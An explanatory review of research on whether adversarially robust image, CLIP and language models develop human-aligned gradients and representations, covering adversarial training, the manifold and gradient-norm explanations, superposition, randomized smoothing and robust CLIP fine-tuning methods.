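# Does adversarial robustness produce human-aligned representations in language and multimodal models?

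## Adversarial robustness, human-aligned representations, and the finding in image classifiers

Adversarial robustness is a model's ability to keep giving the right output when someone has slightly changed the input to make the model fail. Researchers developed training methods for it mainly as a security measure, but the methods had a side effect in image classifiers, which are networks that take a picture's pixels and return a score for each class on a fixed list. The effect appears when someone changes a photograph's pixels little by little to raise the score for "dog". With an ordinary classifier, the photograph only becomes grainy, yet the network now classifies it as a dog with high confidence. If the classifier was trained for robustness, something like a dog appears in the picture.

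Many researchers took this as a sign that robust classifiers rely on visual features that people also use. If so, their representations, the vectors they compute between input and output, are more human-aligned than those of ordinary networks. The best-known evidence comes from images. But small adversarial changes also fool text and speech models, and engineers use related methods to train those models to resist them, so this training might make their representations more human-aligned too. This is harder to test than it was for images, partly because changing a sentence is different from changing a pixel.

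### Adversarial training

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to make a model fail, that should not change a person's judgement of the input. The threat model is the set of changes the attacker is allowed to make, which defines "small". For images, it usually limits the size of the change. One common limit lets each pixel value move by at most 8/255 of its full range (a bound on the $\ell_\infty$ norm). Another limits the square root of the summed squared changes (the $\ell_2$ norm), so an attacker can concentrate the change in a few pixels or spread it over all of them.

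Adversarial training means training a model on the worst perturbations found within a threat model. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as two nested problems:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

Here $x$ is an input, $y$ its correct label, $\theta$ the network's parameters and $S$ the threat model, or set of allowed changes. The loss $L$ is a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse. In the inner problem, the attacker finds the change $\delta$ in $S$ that makes the current network's loss largest. In the outer problem, the trainer adjusts $\theta$ to keep the loss on these changed inputs low, on average over the data. If $S$ contains only $\delta = 0$, the formula reduces to ordinary training.

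Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network of realistic size, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent. The method needs the input gradient, $\nabla_x L$, which gives for every pixel the rate at which the loss would change if that pixel's value rose slightly. (Training normally uses the gradient with respect to the parameters; here the parameters stay fixed and the picture moves.) Each step is

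$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^t + \alpha \,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right)$$

Each step moves every pixel by a fixed amount $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss. The projection $\Pi$ then moves any pixel outside the allowed range back to the nearest edge of that range. Suppose the limit is 8/255, the step is 2/255, and the search starts from the unaltered picture. A pixel whose gradient stays positive rises for four steps, and from the fifth step on the projection holds it at 8/255 above its original value. After the last step, the training algorithm updates the parameters using the altered picture with its original label, then repeats the search on the next batch.

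If the search for harmful perturbations is weak, adversarial training will be weak too. Mądry and colleagues therefore tested the search by restarting it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. This suggests that gradient-based methods will rarely find a worse perturbation, though it doesn't prove that none exists. Their network for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, kept 46% accuracy against the strongest attacks they tried.

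### The observation

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) displayed the input gradient of the loss as an image for a number of test pictures, only clipping and rescaling the values. The gradients looked like noise for standard networks, but for adversarially trained networks they followed edges and other parts of the picture that matter to a person.

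Tsipras and colleagues also followed the gradient over many steps and much further than in training. They had trained on a subset of the photograph collection ImageNet, grouped into broad animal classes, with an $\ell_2$ limit of 1, but they raised the limit to 40 to produce these pictures. They wanted changes large enough to alter what a person sees, which a change of that size may well do, so these are no longer adversarial perturbations in the sense above. The standard network's pictures remained noisy versions of the original, while the robust network's could often pass for members of another class. Tsipras and colleagues called these experiments exploratory. They also found that adversarial training with the full training set lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures.

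Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019) named the effect "perceptually aligned gradients" in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?* An input gradient is perceptually aligned when a person can see that it relates to the class whose score it raises. Kaur and colleagues also found the effect in classifiers made robust by randomized smoothing, which averages a network's scores over many noisy copies of the input, so it isn't limited to adversarial training. Aligned gradients also seem to lead to robustness. In *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022) trained classifiers directly for aligned gradients and got models that resisted attacks better.

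Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, point out that some papers use "perceptually aligned gradients" to mean a single gradient that highlights the relevant parts of a picture, while others use it to mean the ability to draw an object by following gradients over many steps. They also offer one of several explanations of the link between these gradients and robustness, based on how a model responds to changes that lead away from natural images.

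Robust classifiers can be good at generating images. *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier* (Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues, 2019) used one robust classifier per dataset, and no other network, to generate pictures, fill in missing regions and turn horses into zebras. To generate a picture, they sampled a blurry starting image from a simple statistical summary of the class, then altered it by projected gradient descent to raise the class score. The network they used for ImageNet classified only 45% of images correctly but still produced recognisable objects.

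Gradients describe how the output responds to the input. Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, tested the representation itself, which they took to be the activations of the layer just before the class scores. They altered one picture until its representation nearly matched that of a second, unrelated picture. In a standard network, the altered picture still looked much like the original, so two pictures with nothing visible in common had almost the same representation. In a robust network, the altered picture came to resemble the second one, and if they forced it to stay close to the original, the representations would not match, even at distances well beyond the limit used in training. This is the early result that bears most directly on whether robust representations are human-aligned.

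Recent work still finds the effect. Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, show it in gradient maps of an ImageNet network. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) reports that the gradients of adversarially trained face models trace the eyes, nose and mouth.

### Human observers, and starting from noise

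Most of this evidence consists of researchers looking at images and finding them recognisable. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) cautions that the claims of human alignment rest mostly on such visualisations, and that a proper test would need human subjects.

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, used either a standard or a robust network to guide changes to photographs. They showed each result to online participants for a fifth of a second and asked which of nine animal classes it belonged to. They set the $\ell_2$ limit at 30, a size at which random changes do not affect people's answers. The robust network's changes led people to name the intended class about 60% of the time, where chance is about 11%. The standard network's changes had no targeted effect. Blending in a real photograph of the intended class within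 the same limit had none either, so the robust network's gradient carries information about what sways people that a mixture of two photographs lacks. Robust networks still do not fully match people, since the changes had to be about twice as large to disrupt people's answers as often as they disrupted a second robust network's.

In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) generated images from four CIFAR-10 networks by starting with random noise and raising a class score until the network was more than 90% confident. The most robust network, with 71% accuracy under attack, produced recognisable pictures for only a few classes, such as horse, dog and deer. A network with 43% accuracy under attack produced none. The starting point probably explains much of the contrast with the earlier pictures, which began from photographs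 or blurry class averages. Near natural images, a robust classifier's gradient points towards something a person can recognise, but most of what the classifier confidently labels a dog doesn't look like one.

### Captions in place of classes

The nearest relatives of image classifiers are image-text encoders, and the best known of these is CLIP, which Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) at OpenAI introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. CLIP consists of two networks. One turns an image into a vector, the other turns a caption into a vector of the same length, and the two vectors (embeddings) live in one shared space. The measure of fit between an image $x$ and a caption $t$ is cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between the vectors and ignores their lengths:

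$$\cos(f(x), g(t)) = \frac{f(x)\cdot g(t)}{\lVert f(x)\rVert\,\lVert g(t)\rVert}$$

Each training batch contains $N$ images and their captions. The two encoders produce an $N \times N$ table of similarities, with the $N$ true pairs on the diagonal and the $N^2 - N$ mismatched pairs elsewhere. The loss is low when each image is most similar to its own caption and each caption to its own image. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs from a collection of 400 million.

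To classify a picture with CLIP, one writes a caption for each class ("a photo of a dog", "a photo of a frog") and picks the one most similar to the picture. The original question about image classifiers therefore carries over almost unchanged. In *CLIPAG*, Ganz and Elad (2023) replace the class score with the picture's similarity to a caption, take the gradient of that similarity with respect to the pixels, and ask whether a person can see the caption's content in the gradient.

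Ordinary CLIP has the same weakness as ordinary classifiers. Salvatore and colleagues report that a natural picture typically scores about 0.3 against a vague caption such as "an image of a cat", while white noise scores about 0.25. They followed the gradient to produce images that scored at least 0.6, about twice as high as a natural picture, but still looked like noise.

### Where the perturbation goes

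In all of the work so far, the attacker changes pixels. Attacks on sound are similar because a recording is a long list of numbers, and an attacker can shift each one slightly. Text can be attacked in more ways, and the differences between them matter for human alignment.

An attacker can edit the characters or words of a text, for instance by adding a typo or swapping in a synonym. The threat model is then a finite set of discrete edits, so the small gradient steps of projected gradient descent have no direct equivalent, and it is unclear what an input gradient would be. Embedding-space adversarial training avoids this problem by adding the perturbation to the vectors that a text model first substitutes for words or word fragments. Latent adversarial training adds it to the hidden activations, which are the vectors that the model's intermediate layers compute. Both methods use the same min-max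 formula but apply $\delta$ at a different point in the model.

The part of the definition that mentions a person changes when the perturbation is applied to vectors inside the model. A person can check that a perturbed picture, recording or sentence still means the same thing, but can't do so for a perturbed activation or a perturbed word vector, which generally corresponds to no word. Engstrom and colleagues expected robust image models to share features with human vision because the threat model contained changes that people ignore, a premise that is hard even to state for vectors inside the model.

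### What counts as human-aligned

Researchers measure human alignment in at least six ways.

- Readable gradients: a person looks at the input gradient and judges whether it relates to the class or caption.
- Recognisable synthesis: someone follows the gradient for many steps, and people say whether the resulting input shows what it should.
- Similarity judgements: in a two-alternative forced choice, the test that Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) use in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, people and the model each pick which of two items is more like a reference item.
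- Attributions that match human reasons: a method scores each part of the input by its contribution to the output, and researchers compare the scores with the parts that people mark as important.
- Recognisable metamers: researchers construct a synthetic input that gives nearly the same activations as a natural one at some stage of the model, much as in the matching experiment of Engstrom and colleagues, and test whether people recognise it as the same thing.
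- Agreement with preferences: a reward model, which scores responses after training on human choices between pairs of them, ranks new pairs, and researchers count how often people agree.

A model can do well on one of these and badly on another. Even two automatic scores for the quality of generated pictures can disagree. On ImageNet, the robust classifier of Santurkar and colleagues beat BigGAN, a leading image generator of the time, on a score that rewards pictures a separate network classifies with confidence (259 against 233). It did much worse than BigGAN on a score that compares the statistics of generated and real pictures (36.0 against 7.4, where lower is better). Santurkar and colleagues attribute this to the pictures being in effect adversarial examples, which tend to carry over to other networks and inflate their confidence.

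*How Aligned are Different Alignment Metrics?* (Ahlert, Klein and colleagues, 2024) tested how well alignment measures agree across vision models, using measures based on behaviour and on recordings from primate brains. Across 80 models with scores on all 69 measures, the average correlation between measures was 0.198. In a smaller comparison of 42 models, agreement with the image regions that people attend to had no significant correlation with any other measure, including similarity judgements. These correlations are across vision models of many kinds, so adversarial training in particular could still improve several measures at once. But a readable gradient is weak evidence that a model's similarity judgements or attributions are also human-like, and there is no comparable table of correlations for text or sound.

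## Why robust image models have readable gradients, and what the explanations predict elsewhere

The formula for adversarial training does not refer to people or to what a gradient should look like, so the readable gradients of robust classifiers need an explanation. The main explanations depend on different properties of the input. Some of these properties hold for audio as well as images, but several do not hold for text.

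### Directions in which natural images do not vary

Most arrangements of pixel values look like noise, and natural images fill only a tiny part of the space of possible images. Researchers often picture that part as a manifold, a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. Most changes to a photograph move it off this surface, but a few small ones keep it there and produce other natural images.

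Suppose that pictures have only two pixels, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and that $x_2$ is zero in every natural picture. A classifier with the score $x_1 + 5x_2$ then gives every natural picture the same score as a classifier that uses $x_1$ alone. But an attacker can raise the first classifier's score by 0.5 by raising $x_2$ by 0.1. The gradient of that score is (1, 5), which points mostly along $x_2$, a direction in which natural pictures never vary.

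Srinivas and colleagues propose that robust training removes the equivalent of that 5. They call a model off-manifold robust if random changes that lead off the manifold move its output much less than random changes in general do. They then measure how much of the gradient points off the manifold:

$$\frac{\lVert \nabla f(x) - P_x \nabla f(x)\rVert^2}{\lVert \nabla f(x)\rVert^2}$$

Here $P_x$ keeps only the part of a vector along the manifold at $x$. The fraction is 25/26 (96%) for the score $x_1 + 5x_2$ and zero for the score $x_1$. Srinivas and colleagues prove that, for very small Gaussian noise, a model is off-manifold robust to a given degree exactly when this fraction is small to the same degree.

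The theorem links a flat response to the direction of the gradient, but it doesn't explain why training would flatten the response off the manifold in particular, when the usual limits on perturbations apply equally in every direction. Srinivas and colleagues attribute this to the classification loss. Cutting the 5 to zero doesn't hurt classification of natural pictures, while cutting the weight on $x_1$ makes the classifier less accurate, so training can remove off-manifold sensitivity without raising the loss. For linear models with a penalty on large weights, they show that the weights are a weighted sum of the training examples, so they can't point outside the space that the examples span. They have no proof for deep networks.

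A gradient could lie on the manifold and still highlight the sky behind a bird. Srinivas and colleagues therefore divide each picture into a signal, which carries information about the label, and a distractor, which is statistically independent of it. They prove that an ideal classifier's gradients lie entirely in the signal, and they conjecture that people can read a gradient if and only if it lies entirely in the signal. Because the signal is defined by the dataset rather than by what people use, grass counts as signal if cows always stand on it in the training pictures. So the manifold account predicts gradients that show what is informative in the data, which matches what people use only to the extent that the data contain no such shortcuts.

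To test the account, Srinivas and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 with several robust training methods at increasing strengths. They estimated the directions of the manifold with an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs pictures. With little or no robust training, the networks were more sensitive to changes off the manifold than to changes along it. Stronger training first lowered the off-manifold sensitivity and left sensitivity along the manifold roughly constant. Past some point, both sensitivities fell, and accuracy fell steeply too.

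They also compared each network's gradients with those of a diffusion model, an image generator whose own gradients point towards more natural pictures. The similarity rose with robustness up to an intermediate level, then declined. A separate network measured the similarity. Its scores tend to match human judgements, but no person judged these gradients, so the peak is good evidence about the manifold and weaker evidence about readability.

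Another test used pictures of handwritten digits with a letter "A" added as a known distractor. Even the standard network was less sensitive to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit, and this gap was much larger for the robust network.

Earlier evidence in *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (Kim, Seo and Jeon, 2019) also supports this. The paper used a generative network to reconstruct adversarial examples from three small-image datasets, and took the distance between each example and its reconstruction as an estimate of the example's distance from the manifold. Adversarial examples for robust networks lay closer to the manifold than those for standard networks, and closer still when training used larger perturbations. Kim and colleagues conjecture that a standard network's decision boundary tilts along directions in which the data hardly vary, and that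 adversarial training straightens it. They showed this in a two-dimensional example.

They also tested whether the gradients highlighted informative pixels. They deleted the pixels that a network's gradient ranked highest, trained a new classifier on what was left, and measured the drop in accuracy. The drop was generally larger for gradients from networks trained against stronger attacks, so the pixels those gradients ranked highest held more information about the label. The same networks were less accurate on unaltered pictures.

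Salvatore and colleagues show a limit of the manifold account. For each class, they estimated the dimension of the set of images that a network confidently assigns to it, by measuring how many directions the images vary in appreciably. Natural CIFAR-10 images of one class have about 10 dimensions. A standard network's confident set has about 3,060, out of the 3,072 that the pixels allow. Across 18 networks, the more robust ones had sets with fewer dimensions, but the most robust still had about 250. The best network produced recognisable pictures from noise for only a few classes, whose sets had between 80 and 140 dimensions.

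This doesn't contradict the theorem, which covers only tiny changes around natural images.

### The penalty on the gradient

Another explanation starts from the attack. For a small perturbation $\delta$, the loss rises by about $\delta \cdot \nabla_x L$, so the worst perturbation within a limit $\varepsilon$ gives

$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert \le \varepsilon} L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + \varepsilon \lVert \nabla_x L(x)\rVert_*$$

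The last term is the dual norm of the gradient, which measures the gradient's size in a way that depends on how the perturbation is limited. It is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries if each pixel can move by at most $\varepsilon$, and the gradient's Euclidean length if the limit is on the perturbation's Euclidean length. Adversarial training is therefore roughly ordinary training plus a penalty on the size of the input gradient.

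The difference shows up in a linear score $w \cdot x$, whose gradient is simply $w$. Take a picture with four pixels, $x = (1, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3)$, and compare two sets of weights:

| | Sparse weights (2, 0, 0, 0) | Spread weights (1, 1, 1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Score of the picture | 2 | 2 |
| Sum of absolute weights | 2 | 4 |
| Euclidean length of the weights | 2 | 2 |
| Worst score if each pixel can move by 0.1 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
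| Worst score if the perturbation has length 0.1 | 1.8 | 1.8 |

With the per-pixel limit, the attacker can shift all four pixels at once. Every shift hurts the spread weights, but only one hurts the sparse weights. With the Euclidean limit, the attacker must split a fixed budget among the pixels (0.05 each for the spread weights), and the two sets of weights do equally well. The sums can differ far more in real pictures. A gradient spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image has a sum about 55 times its length, while a gradient on a single value has a sum equal to its length.

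The example depends on one pixel being more informative than the rest. For the picture (1, 1, 1, 1), the spread weights would score 4 and fall to 3.6, and the sparse weights would score 2 and fall to 1.8, so both would lose a tenth. The per-pixel limit penalizes reliance on weak features rather than spread weights in themselves. Chalasani, Chen and colleagues (2018) derived this for one-layer classifiers in *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training*. They measure a feature's strength by how closely it tracks the label on average. Each training step tends to shrink the weights of features whose strength is below $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, a feature of strength 0.05 loses weight while one of strength 0.3 keeps it. They also found that adversarial training made attributions sparser in deep image networks, though their theory doesn't cover those networks.

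Each limit on the perturbation corresponds to a gradient penalty, and *Structured Gradient-based Interpretations via Norm-Regularized Adversarial Training* (Gong, Dou and Farnia, 2024) derives the penalties for several limits. If the limit caps the perturbation's Euclidean length in each image patch separately, the penalty is the sum of the gradient's Euclidean lengths in the patches. Training then favours gradients concentrated in a few whole patches.

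Lunk and colleagues give the most careful version of the argument for networks that are not linear. They consider networks with one hidden layer and two classes, and let the number of examples and the width of the network grow while $\varepsilon$ and the penalty on large weights shrink together. In that limit, training selects from among the most accurate classifiers one that minimises

$$\int \lVert\nabla f(x)\rVert_* \, d\mu(x) + \alpha\,[f]$$

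The integral is the average dual norm of the gradient over the data, $[f]$ measures the network's complexity, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between them. The theorem's setting differs from practice because it covers neither deep networks nor perturbations of a fixed size, and for most losses the training objective is similar but not identical to that of standard adversarial training.

Their experiments fit the theory anyway. They measured sparsity with a score that is 0 if all entries of the gradient have the same magnitude and 1 if only one entry is nonzero. For a one-hidden-layer network that told frogs from ships, training with a per-pixel limit raised the score from 0.12 to 0.20. In a deeper network, training with a Euclidean limit did not raise the score, and lowered it slightly at larger limits. Few entries of the robust gradients were exactly zero, so "sparse" here means that most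 entries were very small.

But a sparse gradient isn't necessarily human-like. A gradient on one arbitrary pixel is as sparse as possible, and nobody could read it. The penalty limits how much of the picture the gradient covers, while the data determine which parts. Gong and colleagues had to build experts' gaze maps into the penalty to get gradients that matched where the experts look.

Sparsity isn't necessary for readability either. Tsipras and colleagues turned images of one animal into another using a robust network trained under a Euclidean limit, which doesn't push the gradient towards sparsity. The norm argument explains the pressure on the gradient better than it explains what people see in it. A penalty on the gradient's length shrinks whatever the classifier doesn't need, which, according to the manifold account, is mostly the part that leads off the manifold. The two explanations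 are therefore compatible, but the manifold account better explains why a person recognises a dog in the gradient.

### Overlapping features

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) instead attributes adversarial examples to superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. The overlaps do little harm on ordinary inputs, where few features are active at once. But an attacker can change many features slightly, so that the overlaps add up to a large error in the feature that matters. The perturbation looks like noise because the changed features have nothing in common.

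Gorton and Lewis trained small networks to compress 100 features into 20 hidden units. Networks with more superposition were generally easier to attack, and adversarial training reduced superposition. Among the networks they compared, features overlapped about twice as much on average in the standard networks as in the robust ones. Nobody can measure superposition directly in a real image network, so as a proxy they measured how well a sparse autoencoder could rebuild a layer's activations from a few features at a time. The autoencoder did better on more robust networks.

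If Gorton and Lewis are right that superposition makes networks fragile, robust networks are easier to interpret because each direction in a layer represents fewer features. The evidence for this comes only from small networks, and Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that adversarial examples may have other causes. Less superposition also doesn't guarantee that the remaining features are ones people use.

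### Smoothing, and the link in reverse

Any explanation that depends on worst-case perturbations has to deal with randomized smoothing, a method that researchers have also applied to CLIP. The scores averaged over noisy copies are:

$$\hat f_\sigma(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)}\left[f(x+\eta)\right]$$

The noise $\eta$ is random, not chosen by an attacker. Kaur and colleagues smoothed an ImageNet classifier trained on noisy pictures, using noise with $\sigma = 0.5$ on pixels scaled from 0 to 1. They estimated each gradient step from 20 noisy copies. The resulting pictures resembled the target classes but often lacked overall coherence. For example, one synthesised solar dish was several overlapping dishes. At $\sigma = 0.25$ the steps scattered features of the class across the picture, while at $\sigma = 1$ they tended to produce a single object.

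The manifold account easily explains this. Random noise is spread evenly across all directions, so if natural images have about 20 dimensions out of 3,072, less than 1% of the noise's squared length lies along the manifold. Averaging over such noise therefore flattens the score almost entirely in directions off the manifold. Srinivas and colleagues also tested randomized smoothing and found the same pattern as with adversarial training. The norm argument needs more adjustment because it derives the penalty from an attacker's best perturbation.

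The manifold account also implies the converse, that a model whose gradient lies along the manifold should be hard to fool with small changes off it. Ganz and colleagues tested this by adding a term to ordinary training that favors gradients pointing in a chosen direction. The network never saw a perturbed image during training. They tried some crude directions, such as the difference between the current image and one arbitrary image of the target class, and a more principled one extracted from a diffusion model.

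The table below gives CIFAR-10 results for a ResNet-18, a common convolutional network. Accuracy under attack was measured against a standard set of strong attacks.

| Training | Unaltered pictures | Euclidean limit 0.5 | Per-pixel limit 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Gradient towards one arbitrary picture | 79.5% | 46.6% | 13.5% |
| Gradient from a diffusion model | 78.6% | 55.4% | 24.0% |
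| Adversarial, Euclidean limit | 86.8% | 60.8% | 19.6% |
| Adversarial, per-pixel limit | 82.5% | 56.6% | 37.6% |

Aligning gradients made models considerably more robust, though less so than adversarial training does against the attack used in training. But on STL, a dataset with only 5,000 training pictures, the diffusion-based method beat adversarial training by 66% to 46% when the attack's size was limited by Euclidean distance. Increasing the weight on the alignment term produced more recognisable pictures and greater robustness.

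The result for one arbitrary picture is the most informative, because it fits the manifold account better than the idea that the network has learned human concepts. A single frog photograph shows little about what makes something a frog, but the difference between two natural images still has natural-image structure, and that seems to be enough for much of the effect. The added term also doesn't depend on the gradient's length, so a direct penalty on its size can't be the cause, although the gradients may have shrunk as a by-product.

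### Carrying the explanations over

The manifold account and the norm argument make different predictions about sound. Nearly all possible waveforms are noise, and natural sounds vary smoothly in comparatively few ways, so the manifold account predicts that the gradients of a robust speech network will lead towards sounds that people recognise. The norm argument predicts that, with a limit on each sample of the waveform, the gradient will concentrate on a few moments. A change confined to isolated samples sounds like clicks, so if robust speech networks yield recognisable sounds, sparsity is not the reason.

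The manifold account fails for text because the vectors that stand for real words are isolated points. No small step from one leads to another, so every small perturbation is off the manifold, and perfect off-manifold robustness would mean a gradient of zero. Under the linear argument, the gradient stays within the space that the data span, but for text this usually rules nothing out. A typical model has tens of thousands of word vectors, each with only hundreds or a few thousand numbers, and that many vectors will usually span the whole space. That leaves only the weak prediction that the gradient should favour directions in which words differ a lot and in ways that matter for the label.

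The norm argument also applies to text, where it makes a sharper prediction. If the perturbation of each word vector has its own Euclidean limit, the penalty is the sum of the words' gradient lengths, by the same reasoning that Gong and colleagues apply to image patches. A gradient of length 2 on one word then incurs half the penalty of gradients of length 1 on four words, so training should make the output depend on fewer words. With a single Euclidean limit on the whole text, the two penalties are equal and this preference disappears. The argument doesn't establish in either case whether the words the output depends on are the ones a person would pick.

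If the attacker edits characters or words, neither account applies directly. Training should make the model insensitive to the permitted edits, which is human-like only when those edits preserve the text's meaning. Salvatore and colleagues suspect that language models share the deeper problem of image models, in that vast numbers of gibberish texts make any given next word likely. Training against a list of permitted typos or synonyms would barely change how the model responds to those texts.

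With hidden activations, the manifold is the set of activations that natural inputs produce. The layers after the perturbation should become insensitive to activations that never occur in practice. But the input gradient also depends on the layers before the perturbation, which no attack has constrained, so we can't infer whether people could read it. Training can also weaken a hidden perturbation by rescaling activations, which it can't do with pixels. If a network doubles every activation in a layer and halves the weights that receive them, its output stays the same but a perturbation of fixed size has half the effect, unless a normalisation step prevents this. Superposition gives the clearest prediction, which is that the perturbed layer should have fewer overlapping features. This is an extrapolation, because Gorton and Lewis perturbed inputs rather than hidden layers.

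| Where the perturbation goes | Manifold account | Norm argument |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels, with a caption in place of a class | Gradient shows the caption's content near natural images | Sparse gradient with a per-pixel limit only |
| Samples of a recording | Following the gradient gives recognisable sound | A few isolated moments with a per-sample limit |
| Word vectors | Little: real words are isolated points | Fewer influential words if each word has its own limit |
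| Characters or words | No direct prediction | No direct prediction; insensitivity to the permitted edits |
| Hidden activations | Later layers insensitive to unnatural activations; nothing about input gradients | Smaller gradient at the perturbed layer; nothing about input gradients |

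## Gradients and image synthesis in adversarially trained CLIP image encoders

CLIP has no fixed list of classes, so anyone who trains it adversarially has to choose what a perturbed image should still match. Researchers have tried the image's caption, the name of its class, and the embedding the image had before the perturbation. They start from a trained CLIP model, keep the text encoder fixed, and fine-tune the image encoder with a new loss.

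### Three losses

In the formulas below, $f$ is the image encoder during fine-tuning, $f_0$ is the original image encoder and $g$ is the text encoder. Ganz and Elad match a perturbed image with its caption $t$:

$$\min_f \sum_{(x,t)} \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_2 \le 1.5} L\big(f(x+\delta),\, g(t)\big)$$

The loss $L$ falls as the two embeddings become more similar, and the inner search takes five steps of projected gradient descent. Ganz and Elad trained on captioned images from four web collections, with an effective batch size of 40,960 pairs. They call the resulting model CLIPAG, short for CLIP with perceptually aligned gradients.

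Their main model, ViT-B/32, is a vision transformer, a network that cuts each image into square patches (here 32 pixels wide). An image of 224×224 pixels has 150,528 colour values, so a perturbation of Euclidean length 1.5 comes to about 1/255 per value if spread evenly. That is a weak attack by the standards of robustness research. Ganz and Elad wanted readable gradients more than robustness, and earlier work on classifiers suggested that a small perturbation limit would be enough for this. They also worried that training against a stronger attack would change the encoder so much that it would lose much of what it had learned.

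TeCoA, a method by Mao and colleagues, matches the perturbed image with the name of its class. The name stands for text-guided contrastive adversarial training. It uses the labelled photographs of ImageNet, with a caption $t_k$ for each of the $K$ classes. For an image of class $y$, the loss is

$$L_{\text{TeCoA}}(x,y) = \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon} -\log \frac{e^{\cos(f(x+\delta),\,g(t_y))}}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{\cos(f(x+\delta),\,g(t_k))}}$$

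This is the usual loss for a classifier, with similarities to captions in place of class scores. *Navigating the Trade-off* (2025), a review of such defences, explains that the loss uses captions because ordinary adversarial training breaks the match between images and text that CLIP originally learned. CLIP then loses the ability to classify pictures by captions that the fine-tuning never used. According to *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025), Mao and colleagues used a two-step attack with a limit of 1/255 and trained for ten passes through the data. Later work got better results from a ten-step attack and two passes.

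Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, point out two weaknesses of TeCoA. It protects only the captions of the ImageNet classes, so the similarities to other captions can shift a great deal. And cosine similarity ignores the length of an embedding, so training can change the lengths arbitrarily, which harms any system that uses the whole embedding. Their own method, FARE (fine-tuning for adversarially robust embeddings), needs neither captions nor labels. It keeps the embedding of the perturbed image close to the one that the original encoder gave the clean image:

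$$L_{\text{FARE}}(x) = \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon} \lVert f(x+\delta) - f_0(x)\rVert_2^2$$

Since $\delta = 0$ is among the allowed changes, a low loss also means that clean images keep roughly their old embeddings. Schlarmann and colleagues prove that this preserves the similarity to every caption, whether or not it describes an ImageNet class:

$$|\cos(f(x),g(t)) - \cos(f_0(x),g(t))| \le \frac{2\,\lVert f(x)-f_0(x)\rVert_2}{\lVert f_0(x)\rVert_2}$$

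If an embedding of length 10 moves by 0.2, for example, no caption's similarity can change by more than 0.04.

A FARE encoder can therefore replace the original in a larger system. Schlarmann and colleagues tested this in LLaVA, a language model that receives images through CLIP, without retraining any other part. With the original encoder, LLaVA averaged 76.2 on four captioning and question-answering tasks, but only 2.3 when an attacker could change each pixel value by up to 2/255. With the FARE encoder trained at that limit, it averaged 71.1 without the attack and 33.2 under it. With the TeCoA encoder, it averaged 61.6 and 28.3.

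Of the three methods, FARE also best isolates the effect of robustness on a representation. Because $f$ begins as a copy of $f_0$, the loss without perturbations would be zero from the start, and training would change nothing. Any difference between a FARE encoder and the original therefore comes from the perturbations. With CLIPAG and TeCoA, the extra training on captions or labels could cause some of the difference.

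More recent methods mostly combine these ideas. *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes PMG-AFT and AdvFLYP. PMG-AFT trains on a labelled task while keeping the predictions close to the original model's. AdvFLYP trains on captioned web images, as CLIPAG does, and keeps both embeddings and predictions close to the original's. The paper also proposes a method that uses the original text encoder's responses to limit how far each image's embedding may drift. The aim of this work is accuracy on new classes, with and without an attack. Researchers have also adapted FARE to text encoders.

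### Gradients and drawings with CLIPAG

Ganz and Elad compared the gradients of three encoders on ImageNet photographs and some cartoons. With standard CLIP, they saw only a blocky pattern that follows the transformer's patches and nothing related to the caption. Randomized smoothing of the same model made the pattern less blocky and the gradient somewhat more readable. The adversarially trained encoder gave the most readable gradients. This agrees with what the manifold account predicts, but the evidence is a figure with a handful of examples that Ganz and Elad judged by eye.

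Ganz and Elad judged GradCAM heatmaps in the same way. GradCAM is an attribution method that uses a network's gradients to draw a heatmap over the picture. CLIPAG's heatmaps fitted the named objects better than standard CLIP's did, and changed less under adversarial attack.

Ganz and Elad also tested the encoders quantitatively on drawing. They used CLIPDraw, an existing program that starts with a set of curves and adjusts them until CLIP gives the drawing a high similarity score with a caption. According to the CLIPDraw paper, the results are often unrecognisable unless the program scores many randomly altered copies of the drawing at each step. This is called augmentation, and it helps because a pattern that fools the encoder in one copy often fails in the next. Ganz and Elad had ChatGPT write 100 artistic captions and ran CLIPDraw on each caption with each encoder, with and without augmentation.

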